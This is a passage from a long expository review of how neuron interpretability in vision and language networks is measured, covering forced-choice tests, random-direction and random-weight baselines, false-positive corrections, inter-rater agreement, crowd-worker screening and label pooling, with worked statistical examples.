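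Scores dropped drastically when the test images moved from the extremes to the 99th percentile, and declined further as the task got harder. Raters who saw synthesized reference images scored close to chance once the test images were no longer extreme. People learned from the top examples to recognise other top examples, but not to predict how the neuron responds to an image in the top 1%.

Neurons that did well on the easy test didn't reliably hold up. The size of a neuron's drop had little to do with its original score, so the easy test is a poor way to find the neurons that people understand more generally. (By mistake, only 63 of the 80 neurons in each network were the same at every level of difficulty. Restricting the analysis to those 63 gave the same picture.)

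The harder test would be unfair if neurons behaved one way at the extreme and another way further down, because the reference images would then illustrate the wrong behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues looked at the distribution of activations for 15 GoogLeNet neurons and found a single hump that tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the end. They conclude that the harder test images probably reflect the same kind of behaviour as the easy ones.

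That argument is weaker than it looks, because several unrelated kinds of image can each produce a spread of activations, and the spreads can add up to one smooth hump. The recipe neuron in the invented example at the start could have such a distribution, with recipes producing the highest activations and email headers and football reports producing lower ones. The check also covered GoogLeNet, while the harder tests used the two versions of ResNet-50.

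The fall in scores has at least two possible explanations. The neurons may respond to a wider mix of things at lower activations, in which case the top examples give a misleading picture of them. Or they may respond to the same thing throughout, but in a form that is hard to see, such as a small patch of fur in the corner of a photograph. Cammarata had the second problem with faint curves. Highlighting the region where the neuron fires would help to distinguish the two explanations. If scores recovered, raters had overlooked the pattern.

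### Why the score isn't a share of neurons

A score of 80% means that raters answered 80% of the questions correctly, not that 80% of the neurons are interpretable. Raters can answer correctly even for a neuron with several meanings. For example, one InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cats and cars. If the reference images include both, and the test images show a cat and a bowl of fruit, any rater will choose the cat, so the neuron could score 100% without being monosemantic.

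The number of reference images affects such a neuron more than a pure one. Suppose half of its strong images show cats and half show cars, its weak images have no theme, and the rater always recognises cats and cars. With one reference image, the strong test image matches it half the time and the rater guesses otherwise, so the score is 75%. With nine, the chance that none matches the test image is 1 in 512, so the score is almost 100%. Some of the improvement that Borowski and colleagues found could come from neurons like this, but some must also come from pure neurons, because several images make it easier to see which property matters.

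A rater can also choose the correct test image without knowing what the neuron detects. Zimmermann and colleagues mention a hypothetical neuron that detects feathers. Its top photographs would probably show birds, so a rater might decide that it detects birds, or beaks. The strong test image would probably show a bird too, so the rater would choose correctly despite the mistake. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when people chose correctly and couldn't explain why. They had picked nine of the 45 neurons in their first experiment for looking especially interpretable, but people did only slightly better on these than on randomly chosen ones.

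The reverse can happen as well. A neuron may respond to exactly one thing that raters fail to notice, and score 50%.

Even if correct answers did require understanding, we couldn't tell from an average score how many neurons people understood. An average of 80% could mean that every neuron scored 80%, or that 60% of neurons scored 100% and people guessed on the rest. Zimmermann and colleagues found considerable differences between neurons in the same network, so the neurons don't all score the same, but that doesn't tell us what score a neuron needs to count as understood. Luck would again be a problem with any cut-off, because with 30 answers, a neuron whose true score is 80% has a standard error of about 7 points and could easily score 73% or 87%.

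### The weaker firings

Elhage and colleagues had hoped that neurons with clean top examples would usually be clean at lower activations too. They later added a caveat to their paper saying that further experiments had made them less optimistic, at least for models designed to have clean strong activations.

Such a design can raise the reported fraction of interpretable neurons by removing unrelated features from a neuron, or merely by making its activations for them too weak to appear among the top examples.

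The informal sorting of about a thousand examples for the "left" and "right" neuron is the team's most concrete evidence that weak activations can include features the top examples miss. It covers only one neuron, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, although the team had the same impression from looking at a variety of others. They still think clean top examples are worth knowing about, because such examples may mean the neuron represents one feature more strongly than the rest.

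How much weaker firings affect a reported fraction depends on how a study samples them. Suppose a language-model neuron fires on 10,000 passages. In 100 of them its activation is about 10, and 95% of these are about music. In another 900 it is about 5, and 60% are about music. In the remaining 9,000 it is about 1, and only 10% are about music.

| Sample | Share about music |
|---|---|
| The strongest firings | 95% |
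| Equal numbers from each of the three levels | 55% |
| All firings, weighted by activation | 31% |
| All firings, at random | 15% |

This neuron would pass an 80% rule only on the first sample. The second sample resembles the sampling in Bricken and colleagues' study, and the third resembles Cammarata and colleagues' measure for the curve detector. Which of the four figures is appropriate depends on the question. The weighted share is the most relevant to what a later layer mostly receives from the neuron. The last row is the most relevant to whether a randomly picked firing is a sign of music, and it shows that it usually isn't.

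### Cases that the neuron misses

Sampling the whole activation range still leaves out every input on which the neuron doesn't fire. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 passages about music. One neuron fires on 500 passages, 475 of them about music. Another fires on 10,000 passages, 9,500 of them about music. The name "music" fits 95% of the firings of both neurons, but the first neuron misses 9,525 of the passages about music, while the second misses only 500.

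A rater who looks at examples from each neuron would see much the same thing. Showing more examples wouldn't help, because all 500 passages from the first neuron would still be 95% music. The examples can show how often the pattern is present when the neuron fires, but not how often the neuron fires when the pattern is present, because they were all chosen for making the neuron fire.

When the examples are text, raters can sometimes see cases that the neuron misses. A rater who suspects that a neuron responds to "apple" might spot an unhighlighted "apple" in the same snippet. This works for common words but much less well for topics, because the missed cases will mostly be in other documents.

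The weakly activating images in a forced-choice test don't solve the problem, because they come from the opposite end of the activation range. Suppose a neuron responds only to brown dogs, and the images that activate it least show people. A rater who concludes from the reference images that the neuron responds to all dogs will still choose correctly every time. A test pair showing a brown dog and a white dog would expose the mistake.

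A researcher building such a pair has to start from the name and collect images that fit it, whatever their activations, as Gale and colleagues did with Monarch butterflies. A rating study could run a similar check. After the rater writes down a name, a search program could find other inputs that fit it, and the rater could then see how many of them fail to activate the neuron before giving a verdict.

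## Patterns that raters find where there may be none

Ten sentences picked at random sometimes seem to have something in common. Four might mention a relative and three might be questions, and a rater may settle on "family conversations". The share of meaningless sets that a rater accepts as having a pattern is the rater's false-positive rate. Without it, a reported fraction of interpretable neurons is hard to interpret, because raters who accept 14% of meaningless sets would report that 14% of neurons were interpretable in a network where none were. Elhage and colleagues expected some false positives in Anthropic's blinded ratings but didn't measure how many.

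### Ten sentences from BERT

Bolukbasi and colleagues included meaningless sets in their study of BERT. They treated the 768 coordinates of the model's final output vector as neurons. They ran sentences from four text datasets through the model and, for a given neuron and dataset, took the ten sentences with the highest activations.

They also took the ten highest-scoring sentences along random directions. A random direction is a weighted sum of all 768 numbers with randomly chosen weights, whereas a neuron has a weight of 1 on one number and 0 on the rest. Other sets contained ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether it was random.

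| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Number tested | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activations of a neuron | 25 neurons | 20 (80%) |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 directions | 27 (82%) |
| At random | 29 sets | 4 (14%) |

The annotators rejected most of the random sets, so they weren't accepting sets indiscriminately. The top sentences for most neurons probably did share something, but so did those for most random directions, which nobody would expect BERT to use for anything in particular. The study is small, and the 95% interval for the neurons' advantage over random directions runs from −22 to 19 percentage points, which rules out a large advantage but not a modest one.

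The patterns also changed with the dataset. For example, neuron 221's top sentences from any one dataset suggested a clear pattern, but the pattern differed between datasets. Across the four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. A researcher who used only one dataset would have missed some of these patterns and might have called many of the neurons monosemantic.

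### Why random directions looked meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations, which account for different parts of the result.

One source of these patterns is local coherence. BERT gives similar sentences similar output vectors, so if a sentence lies far along some direction, its close neighbours usually do too. The top ten sentences for any direction therefore tend to include groups of similar sentences, which explains why random directions did as well as neurons.

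Another cause is that common text datasets each cover only a narrow, idiosyncratic slice of the sentences possible in English. The sentences at the far end of a direction therefore depend on which dataset the researcher uses, which explains why the pattern changed from one dataset to the next.

The remaining explanation is annotator error, since people sometimes see patterns in noise. The 14% rate for the random sets gives a rough idea of how often this happens, and it is much too low to account for the 80% and 82%.

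In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, Neel Nanda (2024) attributes the change between datasets to superposition. If BERT's features are directions that don't line up with single coordinates, many features will contribute to any given coordinate. The top examples then show whichever feature in the dataset contributes most.

Suppose sentences about music add 5 to a coordinate, sentences about family quarrels add 4, and sentences with dates add 3. In an encyclopedia with many articles about bands, the top ten sentences will all be about music. In a collection of novels that rarely mention music, the top ten will be about quarrels. Combining the two datasets wouldn't expose the problem, because the top ten would still be about music. A rater would have to look further down the activation range to find the quarrels and the dates. A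 broad dataset therefore protects against the illusion only if the researcher also samples weaker activations.

### From BERT's output to MLP neurons

The BERT result doesn't directly apply to the neurons that Anthropic's raters judged. Elhage and colleagues describe the study as a warning about MLP neurons, but Nanda, who also worked on the SoLU paper, points out that the study's "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's residual stream. No activation function singles out particular coordinates there, so one should expect roughly a tie between neurons and random directions.

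In an MLP layer, by contrast, neurons could well be more interpretable than random directions, but this has to be tested by experiment. However, according to Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that individual neurons in vision models didn't seem more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. Anthropic's study didn't make this comparison, so we don't know whether its 35% for ordinary models is higher than the figure for random directions in the same layers.

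The dataset problem carries over more easily because it doesn't depend on the missing activation function. Any polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning in a dataset where only one of its features is common.

Elhage and colleagues respond to the BERT study when discussing the neurons they explored informally. They say they aren't very confident in most of their interpretations, but that several factors make certain misunderstandings less likely. Their paper contains evidence that the BERT annotators lacked, such as the match between what the base64 neuron responded to and the tokens it made more likely. A spurious pattern in the top examples would match those tokens only by chance, so the match is good evidence that the neuron's name is right.

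Checks like this support the interpretations of particular neurons, but they do little for the 35% and 60%, because the raters couldn't make them.

### Networks with random weights

A pattern can also be real but have little to do with what the network learned. Some regularities in text will show up in the activations of any network that processes it. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer, then training a sparse autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations.

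Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of a recognisable context, such as computer code, and the team couldn't make much sense of these. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

That seems right, but the team didn't report what fraction of the shuffled model's features a rater would accept, and that fraction would depend heavily on the rubric. Raters following Anthropic's earlier instructions, which allowed a single word to count as a rule, would accept a feature that fires only on "file", even though the network that produced it had learned nothing. Raters who counted only broader concepts would reject it.

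Later work found that random networks can be harder to tell apart from trained ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version of each model, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. Another version kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output), and a third used the weights from before training.

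The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every version and sampled 100 features from each. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in a text had activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions of the smallest model scored noticeably lower. Heap and colleagues compare the result for the smallest model to an earlier finding by Bricken's team that automatic scores could separate trained from random one-layer models.

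In a further version, each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, and the scores were near chance. A word such as "file" then had no consistent representation for an explanation to describe. This makes it unlikely that the scoring method was just lenient. The features in the random networks seem to have followed real but simple regularities, with activations concentrated on one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, activations were spread over more tokens in later layers, as expected if the features there were more abstract.

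A random layer can preserve patterns in text. Suppose an input vector x is a sum of a few active features, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and z lists how strongly each is present. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the same few features active, so a sparse autoencoder may be able to recover them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with activation functions make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

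In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged but randomised parts of the autoencoder. The encoder weights determine when each feature fires, and the decoder weights determine which direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. In the main experiments, on Gemma-2-2B, a language model wrote a description of each feature from up to 15 of its top examples. A second instance then used the description to predict which of 100 new sequences activated the feature. Half of them did, so guessing would give a score of 0.5.

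Features from a fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 on average, and features from one whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting points scored about 0.88. The small gap is less surprising given how much the constrained autoencoder could still learn. Its decoder directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, which is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Its encoder was also free to learn when each feature should fire.

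Freezing the encoder is a better test for a rating study, because a random weighted sum then determines what activates each feature, much as in BERT's random directions. Training could adjust only the firing threshold and the decoder. About 30% of these features still scored above 0.7. That is well below the 82% of random directions in which both BERT annotators found a pattern, although the models and raters also differ. The gap may be partly because Korznikov and colleagues required a description to predict new activations at various strengths, while the BERT annotators only had to find a pattern in ten top sentences.

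Neither study gives a false-positive rate for people judging neurons, because both used language models to score autoencoder features. Both argue for routine random baselines, and neither concludes that sparse autoencoders find nothing real in trained models.

### Correcting a reported fraction

If a study knows how often its raters make mistakes, it can correct its reported fraction. Let t be the true share of neurons whose examples have a real pattern. Raters miss a share m of these neurons and wrongly accept a share f of the others. The reported share is then

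r = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

Solving for t gives

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-positive rate)

The table applies this to the 35% and 60% from Anthropic's blinded ratings, with a miss rate of 10%. These error rates are illustrative, since the SoLU study measured neither.

| False-positive rate | Ordinary models, 35% reported | SoLU models, 60% reported | Gap in points |
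|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39% | 67% | 28 |
| 14% | 28% | 61% | 33 |
| 30% | 8% | 50% | 42 |

The estimated share of interpretable neurons in ordinary models depends heavily on the false-positive rate. Raters accept 35 of every 100 neurons in these models. If the false-positive rate is 14%, about 10 of those 35 are mistakes. At 30%, about 27 are. The estimate for SoLU models changes less because they have fewer uninterpretable neurons for raters to accept by mistake.

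The gap between the designs grows as the false-positive rate rises, so errors that affect both models equally can't have created it, though unequal errors could have. For the true shares to be equal, a false-positive rate of 14% for ordinary models would require a rate of about 49% for SoLU models, again with a miss rate of 10% for both. Such a large difference seems unlikely, though SoLU's cleaner highlights could have made raters somewhat more lenient.

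The 14% figure for Anthropic's raters is uncertain because it comes from only four of 29 random sets, which gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 31%. It also counts only the sets in which both annotators saw a pattern, so each annotator must have seen patterns at least as often. If the two had equal rates and made their mistakes independently, each would have accepted 37% of the random sets. On the other hand, Anthropic's raters needed one rule to explain 80% of the strongest firings, and random snippets would rarely meet that standard.

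Random snippets may also be too easy to reject. The neurons that raters should reject are often polysemantic, and the top examples for one might include twelve snippets about music and eight about law. A rater is more likely to accept such a set by mistake than one with no theme.

The correction also can't fix every false impression. With a false-positive rate of 14% and a miss rate of 10%, the BERT figures become 87% for neurons and 89% for random directions. Both sets of sentences really do tend to have patterns, which the formula doesn't remove. A study has to compare neurons with random directions in the same layer to claim that neurons are special, and compare the trained network with a random one to claim that a pattern reflects what the network learned.

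A rating study could measure its own false-positive rate by hiding decoys among the neurons. A decoy could mix top snippets from several neurons, so that the highlights look normal but no single rule covers them. At one or two minutes each, 60 decoys would take a rater one to two hours. If the rater accepted 14% of them, the 95% interval would be roughly 5% to 23%, and the corrected share for ordinary models could be from 18% to 35%, before accounting for chance in which neurons the study sampled. Using 240 decoys would take four to eight hours and narrow the range for the corrected share to between 23% and 32%.

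## Who the raters are and how far they agree

Decoys would show how often one rater sees patterns that aren't there, but another rater might make this mistake more or less often. In most of the language-model studies described so far, the raters were the authors themselves. Authors know what kinds of patterns networks tend to learn and will put in hours of tedious work, but there are few of them and they often have a stake in the result. Geva and colleagues used graduate students in language processing, who had similar knowledge and presumably less at stake. Image studies have mostly relied on crowd workers, who are cheap enough for thirty people to judge the same neuron. If these groups judge the same neurons differently, some of the variation in reported fractions comes from the raters.

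### Experts and lay people

Borowski and colleagues compared experts with lay people in their second forced-choice experiment. Ten of the 23 participants were experts, who knew about image networks, and 13 were lay people. The researchers explained the task to the lay group more simply, as guessing which new picture would be a "favorite" image of a computer program. They expected the experts to do better but found no significant difference (p = 0.44).

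With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The test statistic, F(1, 21) = 0.6, corresponds to a gap between the groups of about a third of the within-group standard deviation, and the 95% interval extends to about 1.2 standard deviations. Comparisons among the experts don't suggest that expertise matters much either. Those who had used feature visualization weren't consistently better than those who had only read or heard about it. Computational neuroscientists did about as well as people who work on computer vision or machine learning. The researchers had thought the neuroscientists might do better, because many of them know similar images from experiments on monkeys and rodents. Some of these subgroups had only one member, though.

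The result may not carry over to studies in which raters have to name a pattern, because a forced-choice test only requires them to match pictures. Someone who has never heard of an ibex can still see that a new picture of one belongs with nine others. If asked to name the pattern, the same person might write "goats" or "animals with horns", which give different predictions of when the neuron will fire. Borowski and colleagues also told participants the correct answer after every question, and lay participants in particular said that this helped them learn new strategies.

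Raters' knowledge probably matters more when they are rating neurons that respond to text. One of the SoLU neurons responds to base64, which looks like gibberish to anyone who doesn't recognise it. Two others respond to the word "die", one in Dutch and the other in Afrikaans, and a rater who can't tell these languages apart would describe both the same way.

The experts in the experiment also knew about networks, not about the things in the pictures. *Beyond Top Activations*, a study of how to use crowd workers more efficiently, warns that these workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge, and that neurons in a specialist field may need to be rated by experts in that field. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. A network trained on protein sequences or medical scans would be a good test case. If biochemists and lay people rated the same neurons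 in a protein model, the difference between the fractions they found interpretable would show how much the result depends on what the raters know.

### The strict rater in Anthropic's study

The three raters in Elhage and colleagues' study at Anthropic had similar backgrounds and the same written instructions, but they disagreed about the ordinary models. One judged about 20% of the ordinary neurons interpretable, and the other two judged about 40% to be. Each of them judged about 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable.

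| | Ordinary models | SoLU models | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 20% | 60% | 40 | 3.0 |
| Each of the other two | 40% | 60% | 20 | 1.5 |
| Reported result | 35% | 60% | 25 | 1.7 |

The reported result is close to the average of the three raters. Three raters like the strict one would have reported that SoLU tripled the share of interpretable neurons, while the other two alone would have reported that it increased the share by half. All three found SoLU neurons easier to interpret, but the size of the effect depends on who did the rating.

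Chance probably didn't cause the disagreement. If the raters split the neurons equally and each neuron received one verdict, each rater judged about 100 neurons from ordinary models. The 20-point difference between the strict rater and the others would then be almost four times its standard error.

A rater who was just more reluctant to say "yes" should have passed fewer SoLU neurons as well. By the formula for correcting a reported fraction, a rater who makes errors at the same rates for both designs reports a gap equal to the true gap multiplied by (1 − miss rate − false-positive rate). The strict rater's gap was twice as large as the others', so for rating errors to explain the pattern, this factor must also have been twice as large. It can't exceed 1, so it was at most 0.5 for the other two, and each of them had miss and false-positive rates that added up to at least 50%. For example,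 the true shares could be 20% and 60%, with the strict rater making no mistakes and the others missing 20% of the interpretable neurons and accepting 30% of the rest.

Raters who spend one or two minutes per neuron could make errors that large, but the strict rater's lower tolerance for faint highlights seems a more likely explanation. Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU's effect might be larger under a stricter definition of "interpretable", though they hesitate to draw a strong conclusion from one person's ratings.

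The description of the experiment doesn't specify whether more than one rater judged any of the neurons, and it gives no measure of agreement. Rating the same 60 neurons first would have taken each of the three raters an hour or two and shown which neurons they disagreed about. A study with a single rater, such as the scoring in *Towards Monosemanticity*, can't measure agreement between raters.

### Agreement beyond chance

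The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. This can be high even if neither looks at the examples. Two people who each say "yes" at random 90% of the time will agree on 82% of cases, because both will say "yes" in 81% and both will say "no" in 1%.

Kappa corrects for this. If p is the share of cases in which the raters agreed and e is the share expected by chance, then

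kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e)

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for agreement below chance. The value e is how often the raters' verdicts would match if they were unrelated, given how often each rater said "yes" and "no" overall.

Bolukbasi and colleagues report how often the two annotators in their BERT study agreed that a set of ten sentences had a pattern, agreed that it didn't, or disagreed. They don't report kappa or which annotator said "yes" in the disputed cases, so the kappa values below assume that each annotator said "yes" in half of those cases.

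| Sentences shown | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Disagreed | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 20 | 3 | 2 | 92% | 0.70 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 27 | 0 | 6 | 82% | −0.10 |
| Random sentences | 4 | 14 | 11 | 62% | 0.14 |

For the random directions, each annotator said "yes" to 27 sets plus half of the six disputed ones, or 30 out of 33 (90.9%). By chance, they would both say "yes" in 82.6% of cases and both say "no" in 0.8%, so chance agreement (e) is 0.835. They agreed on 81.8%, so kappa is (0.818 − 0.835) / (1 − 0.835), or −0.10. If one annotator had said "yes" in every disputed case, the three values of kappa would be 0.71, 0 and 0.26.

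The two annotators never rejected the same random direction, and kappa can't be above zero without shared rejections, so the negative value doesn't show that they were careless. Nearly all of these sets seem to have had some pattern, so neither kappa nor the 82% agreement can show whether the annotators were able to tell sets with a pattern from sets without one. A study whose raters accept almost everything needs some examples that they should reject, and decoys would serve this purpose too.

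Kappa is also unstable when one verdict is rare. The 0.70 for neurons depends heavily on the three that both annotators rejected. If one annotator had accepted one of these, kappa would have fallen to 0.50, while raw agreement would have dropped only from 92% to 88%.

The disputed sets also show how often a single annotator saw a pattern in random sentences. Both annotators saw one in only 14% of the random sets, but adding half of the disputed sets gives an average of 33% per annotator. That is close to the 30% false-positive rate at which the corrected share for Anthropic's ordinary models fell to 8%, although Anthropic's rule was harder for random text to satisfy. Requiring both annotators to agree removed more than half of these false positives, while the share of real neurons judged to have a pattern fell only from 84% for the average annotator to 80%.

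Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. The annotators only had to agree that there was some pattern, so they could have had different ones in mind. They could also have seen the same pattern and both been misled by it, as they would have been with neuron 221, whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset.

### Screening crowd workers

Some crowd workers don't try, so Zimmermann and colleagues screened theirs. They admitted only workers with a good record, who had to solve at least five practice questions before the experiment began. Each worker then answered 40 real questions, with five catch trials mixed in that had fairly obvious answers. The researchers excluded anyone who failed the catch trials, still got practice questions wrong on the second attempt, or was unreasonably fast or slow. They also rejected repeat participants, who might have learned from taking part before. They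 kept recruiting until 63 people had passed for each network.

They kept about 76,000 responses and rejected 57,310, including 10,570 rejected only because the person had taken part before. Excluding those 10,570, 38% of all responses came from people who failed at least one other check. In the laboratory, by contrast, participants in the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues missed only 13 of 736 catch trials, and the researchers saw no need to exclude anyone.

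Screening on this scale can change a score considerably. Suppose attentive workers answer 80% of questions correctly and the rejected 38% of responses are pure guesses. Without screening, the score would be 69%. This 11-point gap is about the smallest difference between networks that the study was designed to detect reliably.

Excluding workers for wrong answers on practice questions removed careless workers, but it may also have removed some who were paying attention and found the task hard. The score of about 80% therefore describes people who can do the task, not people in general. The comparison between networks is still fair because the same checks applied to all of them.

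### Labelling pictures instead of judging neurons

In *Beyond Top Activations*, workers see a name that a program has chosen for a neuron, together with 15 images, and select the images that show what the name describes. They don't see how strongly the neuron fires on each image, and they don't have to decide whether the neuron is interpretable. The researchers then calculate how well the workers' labels match the activations. Two workers can agree about whether a picture contains a lizard even if they have different ideas about what counts as a pattern.

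Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain the reason for this design in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an earlier version of the same paper. Unlike ratings of top images, the correlation between activations and labels also reflects weaker firings and the cases that a neuron misses. For N images, it is

ρ = (1/N) Σ aᵢcᵢ

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i, and cᵢ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. Each is first standardised by subtracting its average over all images and dividing by its standard deviation.

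Human labeling is expensive. A worker earns 5 cents for labeling a set of 15 images, which takes about 15 seconds, and Amazon charges another cent, so each label costs $0.004. Having three workers label all 50,000 images in the dataset would cost $600 for one name of one neuron.

Most concepts are too rare for a random sample of images to work, although it would take less effort. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none of those 50, which would leave nothing to correlate with the activations.

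The researchers therefore show workers the images that most affect the correlation, mainly those where the neuron fires strongly and the concept is present. The researchers don't know in advance which images contain the concept, so they estimate this with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They make an image's chance of selection proportional to the size of aᵢcᵢ, using SigLIP's estimate for cᵢ, and mix in purely random selection with a weight of 20%.

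The concept is more common in this sample than it would be in a random one, so the calculation weights the images to correct for this. An image that was 50 times as likely to be selected as it would be at random counts one fiftieth as much. The random 20% gives every image some chance of selection, including those that SigLIP gets wrong, and prevents any image from counting more than five times as much as it would in a random sample.

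The method needs about one-thirteenth as many images as random sampling for the same accuracy, but the reduction depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. The researchers compared the estimated correlation with the true one at 180 images per neuron, using the dataset's own labels in place of workers. For concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, the average error fell from 68% of the true value to 9%. For concepts where it did little better than guessing, the error fell only from 27.1% to 26.8%. The reduction in images could therefore be smallest for specialist concepts, if SigLIP recognises them poorly. Crowd workers are also least likely to recognise these concepts.

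### Pooling unreliable answers

To measure workers' accuracy, the researchers had nine people label each of 600 images for each of ten neurons, and compared the answers with the dataset's labels. The workers had all completed more than 10,000 tasks with an approval rate above 98%, but their answers disagreed with the labels about 23% of the time. Some of these disagreements may be due to errors in the dataset, whose labels are occasionally wrong or ambiguous.

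At an error rate of 23%, most of the images a worker selects for a rare concept would not show it. If 50 of 50,000 images show lizards, a worker who labelled the whole set would correctly select about 38 and wrongly select about 11,500.

Agreement was also low. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.395 for the workers in this test. It was 0.774 when three of the paper's authors labelled 150 images for each of the same neurons. If half of the images showed the concept and raters made mistakes independently, these values would correspond to error rates of about 19% and 6%. The authors may have agreed more because they took more care or because they shared an understanding of what the labels meant. In the main study, the workers' kappa was lower, at 0.274 for one network and 0.191 for the other. The researchers attribute part of this to poor names. For example, one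 program sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters cannot match to images.

A common way to handle unreliable answers is to ask several people and take a majority vote. The researchers instead calculate the probability that the concept is present, given the answers and a prior, which is the probability before anyone answers. If each worker errs at a rate η, Bayes' rule gives

odds after the answers = prior odds × ((1 − η)/η)^(yes answers − no answers)

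With η at 23%, each "yes" multiplies the odds by about 3.3 and each "no" divides them by the same number. The prior can be the same for every image (the researchers used 5%), or it can be SigLIP's own estimate for that image. The table shows the results for three workers, using 90% as an example of a fairly confident SigLIP estimate.

| "Yes" answers | Majority vote | Average | Pooled, prior of 5% | Pooled, prior of 90% |
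|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 | above 0.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.19 |

When two out of three workers say "yes", a majority vote treats the concept as present. If SigLIP gives a prior of 5%, pooling it with the votes makes the concept unlikely to be present, because two workers wrongly saying "yes" is more common than the concept appearing in the image. If the prior is 90%, the concept is probably present even when two of the three workers say "no". In such cases SigLIP's prior outweighs the majority vote, so the result mixes human and machine judgement.

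Pooling reduces the number of answers needed per image by a factor of about 3. Combined with the better choice of images, it makes the evaluation about 40 times cheaper. The main study, with 180 images per neuron and three workers per image, cost $2,160 instead of roughly $90,000. In the test with ten neurons, the correlations from this design were off by about 25% on average with the fixed prior and 20% with SigLIP's prior.

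SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human answers per neuron pooled with the fixed prior. The researchers recommend relying on SigLIP below about 100 answers per neuron, combining it with workers between 100 and 1,000, and using workers alone above 1,000. The main study collected 540 answers for each name, which is in the middle range.

### What the workers' labels showed

The main study compared the names that five programs gave to 100 neurons in each of two image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Linear Explanations, a method that tries to account for a neuron's whole activation range and not just the images that activate it most, had the highest average correlation in both networks. Two programs based on language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers suggest that these two programs choose overly specific names because they look only at images that activate the neuron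 strongly.

The lead over CLIP-Dissect, which came second or close to it in most comparisons, depends on the prior.

| Network | Prior | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5% for every image | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-50 | SigLIP's estimate | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.002 |
| ViT-B-16 | 5% for every image | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.43 |
| ViT-B-16 | SigLIP's estimate | 0.245 | 0.157 | 0.004 |

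With the fixed prior, the workers' answers don't show a clear difference between the two methods. With SigLIP's estimates as the prior, Linear Explanations' lead in ViT-B-16 grows about tenfold. SigLIP's estimates may remove noise that was hiding a real difference, as their better accuracy in the ten-neuron test suggests. But the tested version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to choose its names, so a prior from a similar model may favour it. Estimates from SigLIP 2 gave similar results, but it is a newer model in the same family, so this doesn't rule out the bias.

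All of these correlations are low, which can mean that the program chose a poor name, the neuron has several meanings, or the workers made mistakes. One ResNet-50 neuron fires for both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept could score well. ViT-B-16 had several neurons with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to fire only for Alpine ibex and other mountain goats. Changing the prior would move many neurons across a cut-off for counting them as interpretable, since it more than doubled the average correlation for Linear Explanations in ViT-B-16.

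## Human ratings as the yardstick for automatic measures

If SigLIP can replace several hundred human answers about a neuron, a study might not need human raters at all, which would mainly save money. The forced-choice comparison of nine image networks cost at least $12,000, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing every neuron in 835 networks the same way would cost more than a billion dollars. Having people describe neurons in words is also slow. At 3.6 minutes per neuron, one person would need about 27,500 hours to describe the 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from Meta.

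Automatic measures still have to be checked against human ratings, because only human ratings can show whether high-scoring neurons tend to be the ones people find interpretable. The evidence for this link is much stronger for some measures than for others.

### Similarity among the top images

If a neuron responds to one kind of thing, the images that activate it most strongly should look alike. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to define an interpretability index, the average similarity between pairs of a neuron's top five images. Its main measure of similarity, LPIPS, runs both images through a trained image network and compares the network's internal responses.

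To check LPIPS against people, the researchers simulated the forced-choice test. The program compared each of the two test images with the nine strongly activating reference images and picked the test image with the closest match. In two early parts of ResNet-50, its choices agreed with people's fairly well, scoring up to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was worse in later layers, so the researchers did the rest of their analysis on an early layer.

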